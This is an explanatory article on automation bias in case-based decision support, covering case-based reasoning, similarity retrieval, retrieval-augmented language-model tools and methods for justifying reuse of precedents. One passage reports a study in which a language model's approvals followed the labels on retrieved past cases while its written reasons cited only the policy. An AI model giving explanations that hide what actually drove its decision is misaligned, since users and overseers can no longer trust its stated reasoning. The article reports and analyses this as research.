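# Automation bias in case-based decision support: accepting a past case's answer without justifying it in the new case

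## Case-based decision support and the step people skip

Case-based decision support is software that keeps records of past problems, finds the ones that resemble a new problem, and shows them to a person, who decides. A doctor might use it to find earlier patients with similar symptoms and see what each turned out to have. A judge might use it to look up earlier sentences for similar crimes. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence and cognitive science whose founders thought that people solve many problems more by remembering and reusing a particular episode than by applying general rules.

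Reusing a past case's answer is safe only if whatever made that answer right is also true in the new case. People do not always check this, and may adopt the old diagnosis, ruling or plan just because the two cases look alike. When a computer picked the old case, there is also a risk of automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. However, researchers usually study automation bias in alarms and recommendations, so applying their findings to a screen of past cases requires some argument.

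### What a case contains and how people reuse it

Janet Kolodner's *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (1992) opens with a host planning a dinner. Several guests eat no meat or poultry, and one of them, Elana, is also allergic to milk. Tomatoes are in season, and the host remembers an easy, delicious tomato tart she once made for vegetarians in summer. Elana cannot eat it because it contains mozzarella. The host has replaced cheese with tofu for Elana before, but she does not know how this tart would taste that way, so she drops the idea. She then considers grilled fish, but remembers that another guest, Anne, refused it last time. That fish was served whole, with its head on. Anne has eaten mahi-mahi in a restaurant, where it came as a fillet, more like steak, so the host thinks swordfish might work.

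Each of these memories is a case, and a case has three main parts: the problem (vegetarian guests, summer), the answer (tomato tart) and the outcome (everyone liked it). Kolodner adds any underlying facts and supporting reasoning the system can use. The outcome matters because a failure, such as the fish Anne refused, can be as useful to the host as a success. CLAVIER, a program Lockheed used to arrange composite parts in an oven, drew on one expert's card file of layouts, including those that had not worked.

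Kolodner describes the reuse of a case as a cycle. The reasoner, who may be a person or a program, retrieves some past cases, picks the most promising and proposes a rough answer, usually by lifting all or part of the old one. The next step takes two forms, adapting and justifying. Adapting means changing the old answer to fit the new case, as when a cook replaces the meat in one tray of lasagne with tofu. Justifying means building an argument for the answer by comparing and contrasting the new case with earlier ones. The reasoner then criticises the result, either by looking for similar answers that failed elsewhere or by inventing variations on the case and checking whether the answer still holds. After that, the reasoner tries the answer out, observes what happens, explains any surprise and stores the new case for future use. Steps can be repeated. For example, after criticising an answer,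 the reasoner may adapt it again or look for a different case.

The form of the middle step depends on the style of reasoning. In the problem-solving style, the reasoner builds new answers from old ones. CASEY, an early program for diagnosing heart disease, matched a patient named Newman to an earlier patient named David, but Newman had calcified heart valves and fainted on exertion, and David had neither problem. The program kept David's diagnosis as a base, counted the extra findings as further evidence and added mitral valve disease. In the interpretive style, the reasoner uses past cases to classify a situation or argue about it. *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996) gives the example of a tax lawyer who wants a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer points to similar taxpayers who got the deduction, and must also show that the client's case is closer to theirs than to those of taxpayers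 who did not get it.

Kolodner's scheme pairs problem solving with adaptation and interpretation with justification, but she thinks problem solvers such as planners and diagnosticians need justification too. She says they borrow interpretive methods to judge the answers they have come up with, as the host does when she asks whether swordfish is the sort of fish that Anne will eat. In both styles, somebody has to justify the old answer by comparing the two cases and showing that the reasons for it also hold in the new one. The host tries this with the tart and fails. Elana's allergy is a decisive feature, a fact that would change the right answer if it were different, so the host rejects the precedent, which lawyers call distinguishing a case.

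A reasoner can complete the cycle without justifying the answer, by retrieving a case, proposing its answer, acting on it and storing the result. Kolodner notes that without feedback, a reasoner may get faster at solving problems while repeating the same mistakes. A store of cases could make this worse. If nobody records how an unchecked answer turned out, it goes into the library looking like any other precedent, and the next person to search will find two cases that agree instead of one.

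### Machines that remember, people who decide

A year before that survey, Kolodner's *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding* (1991) proposed splitting the work between a person and a computer. People are good at using similar cases to solve new problems, she wrote, but "not always good at remembering the right ones". Computers are good at remembering, so the computer should supply the cases and the person should make the decision, using those cases as guidelines.

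The Battle Planner is an example of case-based decision support. A student commander enters a plan, and the system retrieves past battles in which someone used a similar plan and sorts them into wins and losses. The student can study these battles and repair the plan, or vary details of the situation one at a time and see how the numbers of wins and losses change, which gives some idea of which details matter. The system does not decide whether the plan is good.

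Builders of such systems also had a more practical reason to leave the decision to a person. According to Leake, a program that adapts old answers needs rules that contain a theory of the subject, such as heart disease or labour law. Yet developers often turn to case-based reasoning because they lack such a theory. Many gave up on adaptation and built what Leake calls "retrieve and propose" systems, which find a case and rely on the user to adapt and evaluate its answer, the part of the job that programmers had found hardest to automate.

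Kolodner's 1991 article mentions "several problems" that people have when they reason from cases, and her 1992 survey describes one of them. A reasoner "might be tempted to use old cases blindly", relying on earlier experience without validating it in the new situation. Later in the survey she takes up the criticism that case-based decisions carry an unsound bias, because people tend to assume that an old answer is right "without justifying it in the new case". She concludes that people need to learn how to justify the suggestions they get from cases. She cites no experiment for the tendency and doesn't estimate how common it is, so the passage is better read as an informed warning than as a finding.

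The warning is in some tension with the 1991 proposal. A better memory is all people need if they are good at using cases and bad only at remembering them, but if they also tend to skip the justification, it gives them more old answers to accept. The two claims can both be true, since someone may be able to compare two cases and still not do it. Whether the division of labour works then depends on whether people make the comparison, and retrieving cases for them doesn't make that more likely.

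Kolodner was writing about human reasoning in general, whether the case comes from memory or from a screen, and she did not blame the habit on machines. She hoped that decision aids would reduce the faults of human reasoning, above all novices' common failure to think of the most appropriate cases. Such aids would supply those cases while "still allowing the human to reason in a natural and familiar way". By her own account, however, that way of reasoning includes taking old answers on trust.

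### Automation bias

In a 1998 study of pilots, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues described a similar problem called automation bias, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, "for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes this study as a starting point. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, defines the two kinds of error the bias leads to. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

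An experiment in Skitka's report measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the screen.

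The aid still improved students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those who did not. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they gave about eleven more correct responses. Subtracting those events from the totals leaves the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. Students with the aid got fewer than six of these right, while students without it got nearly all twelve. Anyone who judged the aid by its average would approve of it and miss how much worse students did with it on those twelve events. The participants were students at an unfamiliar task, so the exact rates should not be applied to doctors or judges.

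The host would make a commission error if she served Elana the tart because the system retrieved a successful dinner for vegetarians. She would make an omission error if she grilled a whole fish because the system failed to retrieve the evening when Anne refused one, even though the host was there and could have remembered it herself.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence against the machine's advice, from strong automation bias, in which the person attends to that evidence and follows the advice anyway. A host shows the weak form if she does not read her guest list, and the strong form if she reads "allergic to milk" but still serves the tart because the system's record of it was so good. They also hold that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise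 the role calls for could have recognised it with enough effort. If Elana never told anyone about her allergy, the host's mistake is not automation bias.

### When the past case comes from a machine

Someone who remembers a case was usually there and knows far more about it than a record would hold. The host of the tart dinner, for example, remembers who came and what they left on their plates. Someone who reads a stored case has only what was written down, and after a dinner where nobody had an allergy, nobody would think to write "no guest was allergic to milk". The decisive feature can be missing from the old record because it caused no trouble at the time. A similarity score computed from the recorded facts can't account for a missing feature, so the user has to think to ask about it.

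The source of a suggestion can also affect how much weight people give it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. They also describe a 2024 trust game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players received advice on whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who already thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an "AI" advised it. The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

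Neither experiment involved a past case, and it is not obvious whether using one would strengthen or weaken the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found both kinds of error wherever decision aids were imperfect. By Jovchevski and colleagues' account of the review, the bias tends to be larger when an aid recommends a specific action and smaller when it only supports the user's own analysis. This suggests that a system that shows past cases and recommends nothing should be among the safer designs. However, Leake counts it as an advantage of case-based systems that real past cases give users "compelling support" for a system's conclusions, and a past case can be compelling even when it doesn't fit the new one. Errors can also be harder to catch with past cases. Skitka's students could have caught the aid's error by looking at a gauge,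 because its directive was false. A past case can be accurate in every detail, and its answer can have been right at the time but wrong for the person now in front of the user, who would then find nothing false on the screen.

### Three kinds of reuse that look alike

Suppose three hosts look up the tart dinner and each serves the tart to a new group of vegetarians. Maria's reuse is justified because she first asks whether anyone avoids milk and learns that nobody does. Tom does not ask, so his reuse is unjustified, but it is right by luck because none of his guests avoids milk. Ruth does not ask either, so her reuse is also unjustified, and it is wrong because one of her guests is Elana.

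Tom and Ruth behave identically until the guests sit down, but Tom's result matches Maria's, since both served the old answer and both were right. Anyone who judges by results will therefore group Tom with Maria and learn nothing about his habit until he has a guest like Elana. Tom himself may take each lucky dinner as evidence that the tart suits vegetarians in general.

Experiments run into the same difficulty. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong for the case at hand, so the term applies to Ruth but not to Tom. In Skitka's experiment, a student who pressed every button the aid named and never looked at a gauge would have scored perfectly on the 88 events where the aid was correct. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system.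 In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Those counts don't show how many of the 29 improvements came from experts who went back to the sample and saw that the advice was right, and how many came from experts who deferred to the advice without checking.

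## How a system picks the past case, and what its similarity score leaves out

Case-based systems usually choose a past case by its similarity to the new one, on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. This assumption holds often enough to be useful, but *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) reviews a good deal of work that questions it. The user needs a case whose answer will help, and similarity is only a proxy for that. For example, the tart dinner was very similar to the one the host was planning for Elana, but the host still couldn't serve the tart.

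There are three common ways to find a similar case. People can label the cases by hand, software can add up the features that two cases share, or a neural network can turn each case into a list of numbers so that software can measure how far apart two cases are.

### Labels and weighted scores

Kolodner favoured labelling each case, when it is added to the library, with features that predict when it will be useful again. She called these labels indexes. The fact that the fish Anne refused was served whole, with its head on, makes a good index, but the date she refused it does not. Choosing indexes takes foresight. A host who labels the tart "vegetarian" and "summer" will find it for her next vegetarian guests, but she will not be reminded that it is a problem for Elana unless she also labelled it "contains cheese".

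A weighted score asks for less foresight. Someone lists the features that might matter and gives each a weight, and the software compares the new case with every stored case:

similarity = (sum of the weights of the matching features) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The stored case with the highest score is called the nearest neighbour. More detailed versions rate each feature's similarity from 0 to 1, so a 62-year-old patient can nearly match a 60-year-old, but simple matching is enough to show how the score behaves.

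Suppose the host's library also includes a record of a winter dinner where she served chickpea curry to eight vegetarians, one of whom was allergic to milk. She is now planning a summer dinner for eight, including Elana.

| Feature of the new dinner | Tomato tart | Chickpea curry |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian guests | match | match |
| Eight guests | match | match |
| Summer | match | no match |
| Tomatoes in season | match | no match |
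| Guest allergic to milk | no match | match |

If every feature has a weight of 1, the tart scores 4/5, or 0.8, and the curry scores 3/5, or 0.6, so the system retrieves the tart, which would make Elana ill. If the host raises the allergy's weight to 4, the weights add up to 8, and the tart scores 4/8, or 0.5, while the curry scores 6/8, or 0.75. With the other weights at 1, the curry scores higher whenever the allergy's weight is above 2. The host therefore has to know how important the allergy is before she can use the system to choose which dinner to copy.

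The score also depends on how the designer divides up the facts. "Summer" and "tomatoes in season" are nearly the same fact, but both count toward the tart's score. If the designer merges them and goes back to equal weights, each dish matches three of the four features, and they tie at 0.75.

A high score is therefore poor evidence that the decisive feature matches. If five features are weighted equally, a case that scores 0.8 has one mismatch, which could be on any of the five. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning (CBR)* (2012) describes a tool for finding past railway accidents that works in the same way. The paper calls the tool's measure "compensatory", meaning that a match on the weather can make up for a mismatch on the signals. A past accident that matches on two of three equally weighted descriptors scores 66%, whichever one differs.

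Even a perfect score covers only the recorded features, and the record of the tart dinner probably has no entry for milk allergies. Software can handle blank entries by skipping them. If it does, the tart matches on all four remaining features and scores 1.0, however much weight she gives the allergy.

Setting the weights more carefully helps only up to a point. An expert or a user can choose them, or software can learn them from past cases. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that most learning methods aim to maximize the share of correct classifications. If one dinner in fifty includes a guest with a milk allergy, a system can ignore allergies and lose very little accuracy, so the learned weight may be small. Wilke and Bergmann argued in 1996 that learning should take the cost of a wrong decision into account, and they got lower decision costs when it did.

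A single set of weights also can't account for the fact that whether a feature is decisive depends on the old answer. A milk allergy rules out the tart but makes no difference to a fruit salad, yet the same weight applies to both. Simoudis and Miller's validated retrieval, which Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by storing a set of tests with each case. The system first finds similar cases, then keeps only those whose tests all give the same result for the new problem as they did for the old one. The tart's test might be "can every guest eat cheese?", and the tart would fail it for Elana's dinner however high its similarity score. The drawback is that somebody has to write the tests for every case.

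### Distance between learned vectors

Many newer systems don't use a list of features. A neural network turns the text or image into a vector, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long, and training adjusts the network so that similar items get similar vectors. For text, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This saves a lot of work, but the system has no weight for the milk allergy that anyone could look up or correct.

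Changing a decisive word can leave such vectors almost the same. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" have a similarity of 0.80, 0.87 or 0.96, depending on which of three models produces the vectors. Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that cosine similarity tends to follow the wording, and reversing an instruction often takes a single word, while rephrasing it can change nearly all of them. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness scored 0.9608 against an instruction to administer it. Frias also audited working software meant to flag rewrites that change an instruction's meaning, and it flagged none of the 56 that did.

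Frias's test sets were small, and the best two of nine set-ups separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared equally many words with the original. The tests also used single instructions, so applying the results to case retrieval is an inference. But a case record is usually much longer than an instruction, so one "no" makes up an even smaller part of it.

### When the nearest case does not look near

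Another problem with images is that the network's nearest neighbour may not look similar to the person using it. A network trained only to sort images into classes can rely on patterns that people don't notice or can't see. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested how much this matters. They asked online crowdworkers to tell butterflies from moths, and chest X-rays that showed pneumonia from normal ones. The workers had no medical training beyond a short introduction to reading X-rays.

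For each task the researchers trained a standard network on the correct labels alone. They also trained what they call a human-compatible network, which learned from people's judgements of similarity as well. To collect these, they showed workers a reference image and two others and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. This gave them 4,000 judgements for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for X-rays. Training then minimised a combined loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing:

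loss = λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (triplet loss)

The classification loss is the cross-entropy. For each image it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The triplet loss deals with the judgements. If d is the distance between two vectors, each judgement contributes

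max(d(reference, chosen image) − d(reference, rejected image) + 1, 0)

This term is zero when the image people chose is at least one unit closer to the reference than the one they rejected. If the chosen image is at distance 3 and the rejected one at 3.5, the term is 0.5, and training moves the vectors to reduce it. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight.

They then compared two ways of picking examples. The neutral policy shows the nearest stored case from each class, such as the most similar butterfly and the most similar moth. The persuasive policy shows the nearest case from the class the network predicts and the furthest case from the other class. Participants never saw the prediction itself. A control group saw a random example from each class. The table gives the share of images that people classified correctly.

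| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, human-compatible network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Neutral, standard network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible network | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Persuasive, standard network | 79.5% | 77.0% |

A highly accurate network can still retrieve cases that lead people to the wrong answer. The standard networks classified 97.5% of butterflies and moths and 97.3% of X-rays correctly. But for X-rays, their nearest neighbours were no more useful to people than random cases, and for butterflies and moths they were clearly worse than random.

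The reason the human-compatible examples did so much better is less obvious. When Liu and colleagues asked people which network's nearest example from the predicted class looked closer to the test image, they chose the human-compatible one only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for X-rays, which is not significantly different from chance. That preference seems too small to explain a 35-point gap. A simulated participant in the butterfly task preferred the human-compatible network's example from the predicted class 70% of the time, but its example from the other class 97.5% of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a better example of the other class.

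Participants could score well under the neutral policy by picking whichever picture looked more like the new one and giving its label, without being able to say what separates a moth from a butterfly. High accuracy therefore does not show that they justified their answers. Copying a neighbour's label is often wrong when similar-looking pictures have different labels, as they sometimes did here. In about 16% of the butterfly and moth judgements, people had picked the image from the wrong class as the more similar one, and the researchers removed those judgements before training the network they used in the experiment.

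### Why persuasive examples raise accuracy

The persuasive policy shows the example from the predicted class that is most similar to the new case and the example from the other class that is least similar, so anyone who goes by appearance will choose the predicted class. The network is right about 97% of the time, so people who follow it are too.

When the network is wrong, the same policy picks the most similar case with the wrong label and the least similar case with the right one, so even someone who compares the two carefully will be misled. Liu and colleagues say the policy could cause over-reliance and do not recommend it in practice. They used it only to test whether their vectors matched human perception. Their experiment could hardly measure the harm, because the network misclassified only one of the 40 images in the butterfly and moth test set.

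The simulations show how little the person needs to contribute. They used pictures of two invented insect species that differ in head and body size, and a simulated person who judged similarity only by tail length and texture, which are unrelated to species. When this person copied the label of whichever stored insect looked most similar, it was right half the time, the same as chance. It was right 75.9% of the time with neutral examples from the human-compatible network, and every time with persuasive examples. The person's comparison gave no justification for these answers. With persuasive examples, they were all correct because the network had already classified every insect correctly and picked examples to match.

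### A written answer on top of the cases

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people had to look at the cases. Tools from 2025 and 2026 often add a language model, so people can get an answer without looking at them. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system retrieves a few documents and puts their text into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages from judgments by similarity score, then has a language model explain why each case is relevant, with a relevance score. According to the paper, similarity methods struggle when very different facts raise the same legal issue, so the best precedent may never reach the model. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), by Korean researchers, includes a harder version of the selection step, in which a language model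 must separate the leading authorities in a set of retrieved cases from cases that only look similar.

Medical tools retrieve cases in much the same way. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) combines keyword matching with vector similarity to search 36,000 patient cases. Half come from real intensive care records and half from a program that simulates patients, so the course of a "similar patient" may reflect the program's rules rather than what happened to a real person.

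How good this kind of retrieval looks depends on how its designers measure success. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a prescribing tool that finds past patients by cosine similarity. One of its measures of retrieval quality is the share of retrieved patients who received the same class of treatment that the new patient actually received. This measure counts a past patient as a good match even if they got the same drug for a different reason.

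In stricter tests, the system must find one particular document. Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), in *UK-PRBENCH*, hid the citations in paragraphs from British judgments and tested whether retrieval models could pick out, from 8,739 candidates, the paragraph of an earlier case that the judge had cited. The best set-up ranked it first for only about half of the queries. This standard is demanding, since other paragraphs might also have been useful. It is also limited, because judges cite precedents they distinguish as well as precedents they follow, and finding the cited paragraph does not settle whether to follow or distinguish it.

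The figure is similar in medicine. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients and tested 15 retrieval models on a library of 53,617 reports. Most of the models ranked the right report first less than half the time. Retrieval still raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, from 56% to as much as about 82%. All the models that answered the questions made some mistakes even when the researchers gave them the right report. For several of the strongest, more than 40% of those mistakes came from answering a different question, for example by adding treatments that the report did not call for at that stage.

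We can learn little about justification from these results because of how the researchers made the questions. To imitate a doctor who consults old reports about a new patient, they changed each patient's age or ethnicity, reworded the medical terms and added unrelated illnesses. They made only changes that kept the correct answer the same, so the old answer always fitted the new patient. A model that copied the right report every time would get full marks, and the test contains no patient like Elana, for whom the nearest case is the wrong one to follow.

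In a written answer, an invented fact is easier to catch than an omission. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that search a single patient's own records. If the model invents a fact, the doctor can follow a link to the source and find that the fact isn't there, though according to the paper few users check. If the search misses an important note, nothing in the answer shows that it is missing, and there is no link to follow. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a related study said they worried about invented facts, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. The same should apply to a search of past cases. If the search finds a patient who recovered on a drug but misses a similar patient who reacted badly to it, the doctor can check the first case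 but has no link to the second.

The written reasons may also leave out how the retrieved cases affected the answer. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a borderline refund request or similar claim, and three nearly identical past cases. When they changed only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points.

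One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek saw it alongside three past cases that should have been denied under the policy. It approved the request in none of six attempts when those cases were labeled "deny", but in all six when they were labeled "approve". It justified one of those approvals by saying that hot water is an advertised amenity "that does not function". A user would read that as an application of the policy and could not tell that the labels had changed the decision. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced the labels' effect from 39.0 points to 29.1.

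Yao and colleagues detected no such pull towards the labels in the largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the facts of the past cases still affected both. With the labels removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial, perhaps because a borderline request looks weak beside a strong one. When a keyword search supplied the past cases, even with correct labels, Opus agreed with human annotators 19.7 points less often than it did with no past cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. The researchers deliberately chose close calls, most of which the policy did not directly settle, so the effect on ordinary requests may be much smaller.

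## How to test whether an old answer fits the new case

Before reusing an old answer, a person has to find out why it was right in the old case, whether those reasons hold in the new one, and whether anything new makes the answer wrong anyway. Ruth's tomato tart would have passed the first two checks. It had suited the earlier guests because it contained no meat and tomatoes were in season, and both were still true at her own dinner. But she served it to Elana without asking about milk, so she missed the new fact that made it the wrong dish.

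In the 1980s, researchers began building programs that make these checks, and later work on legal precedent defined some of them precisely. This work describes what a program or a court should do. Applying it to a doctor or a clerk with a past case on the screen extends it beyond that purpose, but the procedures are explicit enough for a person to follow.

### Checking differences against a causal model

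CASEY, the heart disease program that matched Newman to David, had a component called the justifier. Koton (1988), who wrote CASEY, objected in *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* that earlier case-based systems had no reason "other than coincidence" to expect a copied answer to be valid. She wrote that a system without a causal model finds the best match, transfers the answer and "hopes for the best".

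CASEY could do better because it had access to the Heart Failure program, an older expert system with a causal model of the heart and circulation. The model linked disorders to one another and to the signs a doctor can observe. After CASEY retrieved a similar patient, it listed the differences between the two and passed them to the justifier, which used the model to judge whether each one mattered. If the old explanation still held, CASEY adapted it to the new patient. Otherwise, it discarded the match and had the Heart Failure program work out a diagnosis from scratch.

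In Koton's example, the program CASEY matched a 77-year-old patient called Oprah to a 67-year-old called Mary and found ten differences between them. One was a tenth of a degree in temperature, which was insignificant because both readings were normal and the explanation of Mary's illness did not depend on them.

Another difference looked more serious. Mary's electrocardiogram (ECG) showed a "strain" pattern, which CASEY had used as evidence that the wall of her left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, had thickened. Oprah's ECG did not show this pattern. The justifier searched the causal model for other signs of thickening and found that Oprah had two, a different ECG pattern and an enlarged left ventricle. CASEY therefore kept the thickening in its explanation of Oprah's illness and replaced the evidence for it. Koton calls a difference like this repairable. A difference that CASEY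 can neither ignore nor repair invalidates the match.

A single difference between two cases can invalidate the old diagnosis, even when ten others would not. To identify the differences that matter, CASEY uses information about how each fact contributed to the old diagnosis. A person needs the same information, and a record of only Mary's symptoms and diagnosis would not include it.

This kind of checking can also take little effort. In *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, Koton (1988) reports that the method produced the same solution as the causal model with, on average, about a hundredth of the effort. The figure comes from a program that already had the model, so it can't be applied directly to a doctor. Still, it supports Kolodner's remark that validating a diagnosis is often much easier than generating one.

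Because CASEY relied on the model, it shared the model's gaps. No state in the model used a patient's age or sex as evidence, although both are related to heart disease, so the ten-year age difference between Mary and Oprah could not count against the match. The model also could not represent two conditions that jointly cause a third, so CASEY could have dismissed two differences that mattered only in combination.

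### Repeating the old case's tests

A person can also check an old answer without a theory of causes. *Validated Retrieval in Case-Based Reasoning* (Simoudis and Miller, 1990) describes how support specialists at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, dealt with software failures. The specialists were not experts, but they rarely had to ask one. When a customer reported a failure, they searched a database for solved cases that looked similar. They then ran tests on the customer's problem and compared the results with those in each old case. Once they were convinced an old case was substantially the same as the new one, they examined its solution and reported it to the customer, sometimes with changes.

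They could do this because the old records included the steps that earlier specialists had used to confirm the cause, as well as the fix. Simoudis and Miller give the example of a Mazda that won't start. The library contains three similar Mazdas with the same problem. One had a clogged fuel injector, one a faulty fuel pump and one a leak in the fuel line. The descriptions of the cars give the mechanic little reason to favor any one of these causes, but she can check whether the injector's reservoir contains fuel. If it does, fuel is getting that far, which rules out the pump and the leak. If it is empty, the fault lies earlier in the system, which rules out the injector.

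Simoudis and Miller tested their validated retrieval tool on 200 notes by specialists about operating system crashes, presenting each problem as if it were new. A search on surface features retrieved 22 cases on average, and comparing test results eliminated about four in five of them, leaving 4.5. For three problems that were actually new, the tool cut 61 retrieved cases to 11, and experts confirmed that those 11 were the only relevant ones. Three problems is a small sample. Simoudis and Miller also describe the specialists' own routine, but they evaluated only the tool and didn't measure how often anyone skipped the routine.

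CASEY had its test results before it searched for a match, but the support specialists had hundreds of possible tests, too many to run in advance. Like the specialists, many people who use past cases may not have the fact that would rule out an old answer, and they may have to order a scan or phone a customer to get it.

### Arguing from precedents and varying the facts

A lawyer has to argue from earlier decisions about whether a company still has a trade secret after telling 150 outsiders, because no test on a machine can determine the answer. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes HYPO, a program that constructs such arguments about software trade secrets. HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are kinds of fact that courts have treated as strengthening or weakening a claim. On one dimension, for example, the plaintiff's position gets weaker as more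 outsiders learn the secret.

In a HYPO argument, one side cites its best precedent, the other responds, and the first side replies. In an invented case, Widget-King sues its competitor Cupcake for using a secret that Widget-King had told to 150 outsiders. Cupcake can cite *Midland-Ross*, in which a company that had told 100 people lost. Widget-King can respond with a counterexample, *Data General*, in which a company that had told 6,000 people won. Cupcake can then distinguish *Data General*, because all 6,000 were bound by nondisclosure agreements and Widget-King's 150 were not.

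*Data General* shows that the number of outsiders can't be the whole reason for the answer in *Midland-Ross*, and it draws attention to the agreements. Someone who read only *Midland-Ross* might conclude that the number settles the matter. Looking for a similar case with the opposite answer can therefore reveal why an old answer was right, even when the record doesn't explain it. A retrieval tool that shows only the nearest neighbour makes this harder.

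HYPO can also invent cases by changing the facts. It can strengthen or weaken one side along a dimension, push a fact to its extreme, add facts that introduce a new or related dimension, or move a case towards one that a court has already decided. If Widget-King's 150 outsiders had all signed nondisclosure agreements, *Data General* would support Widget-King's claim. If there were ten million outsiders, agreements might not help, because hardly anyone would still call the information a secret. HYPO can generate this last example, but the user has to judge that ten million people can't keep a secret.

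Rissland and Ashley took the technique from judges. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, a lawyer told the US Supreme Court that Sony should be liable if it sold video recorders knowing that customers would copy protected programmes. A justice asked whether Xerox would be liable if it knew people were making illegal copies on its machines. The lawyer said that, to be consistent, he would have to say yes. The justice called this "a rather extreme position", and Sony later won the case.

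A host can do the same by imagining vegetarian guests whom the tart would not suit.

### When a precedent binds

HYPO produces arguments for both sides but does not determine whether a court must follow a precedent. The philosopher John Horty has worked out an exact answer to that question in a series of articles and a book (Horty, 2025). His basic models describe each case by its factors, which are facts that are either present or absent and that each favour one side.

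In the simpler of his two models, the result model, a precedent won by side A controls a new case if every factor that favoured A is present again and the new case has no factor for side B that the precedent lacked. If A(old) stands for the set of factors that favoured A in the precedent, and the other sets are named in the same way, the test is

A(old) ⊆ A(new) and B(new) ⊆ B(old)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses the same two conditions to define when one case is relevant to another. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. If A won the old case, and the new one is at least as strong for A in every respect, A should win again.

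Suppose the plaintiff won a trade secrets case with the factors {p1, p2; d1}. The defendant had obtained the secret by deception (p1), and the plaintiff had taken security measures (p2) but had also told some outsiders the secret (d1). A new case, {p1, p2, p3; d1}, adds a bribed employee (p3). The bribe only helps the plaintiff, so the precedent controls the new case. In a third case, {p1, p2; d1, d2}, a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart (d2). The first court did not have to weigh that fact, so a later court can distinguish the precedent.

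A precedent's answer may still be right even when a later court is free to distinguish it. The court may decide that deception and security measures outweigh d2 as well and find for the plaintiff again, but it can't draw that conclusion from the precedent alone.

Horty's other model, the reason model, also takes into account the reason the first court gave. Suppose that court said the plaintiff won because of the deception. Its decision then shows that p1 outweighs d1 even without the security measures. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, which Horty wrote with Trevor Bench-Capon, bases the model on the idea that a court's decision must be consistent with how earlier courts balanced the reasons. The new test replaces A(old) with the court's stated reason and leaves the condition on side B unchanged.

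| New case | Result model | Reason model, stated reason p1 |
|---|---|---|
| {p1, p2, p3; d1} | controlled | controlled |
| {p1, p2; d1, d2} | can be distinguished | can be distinguished, by relying on d2 |
| {p1; d1} | not controlled | controlled |

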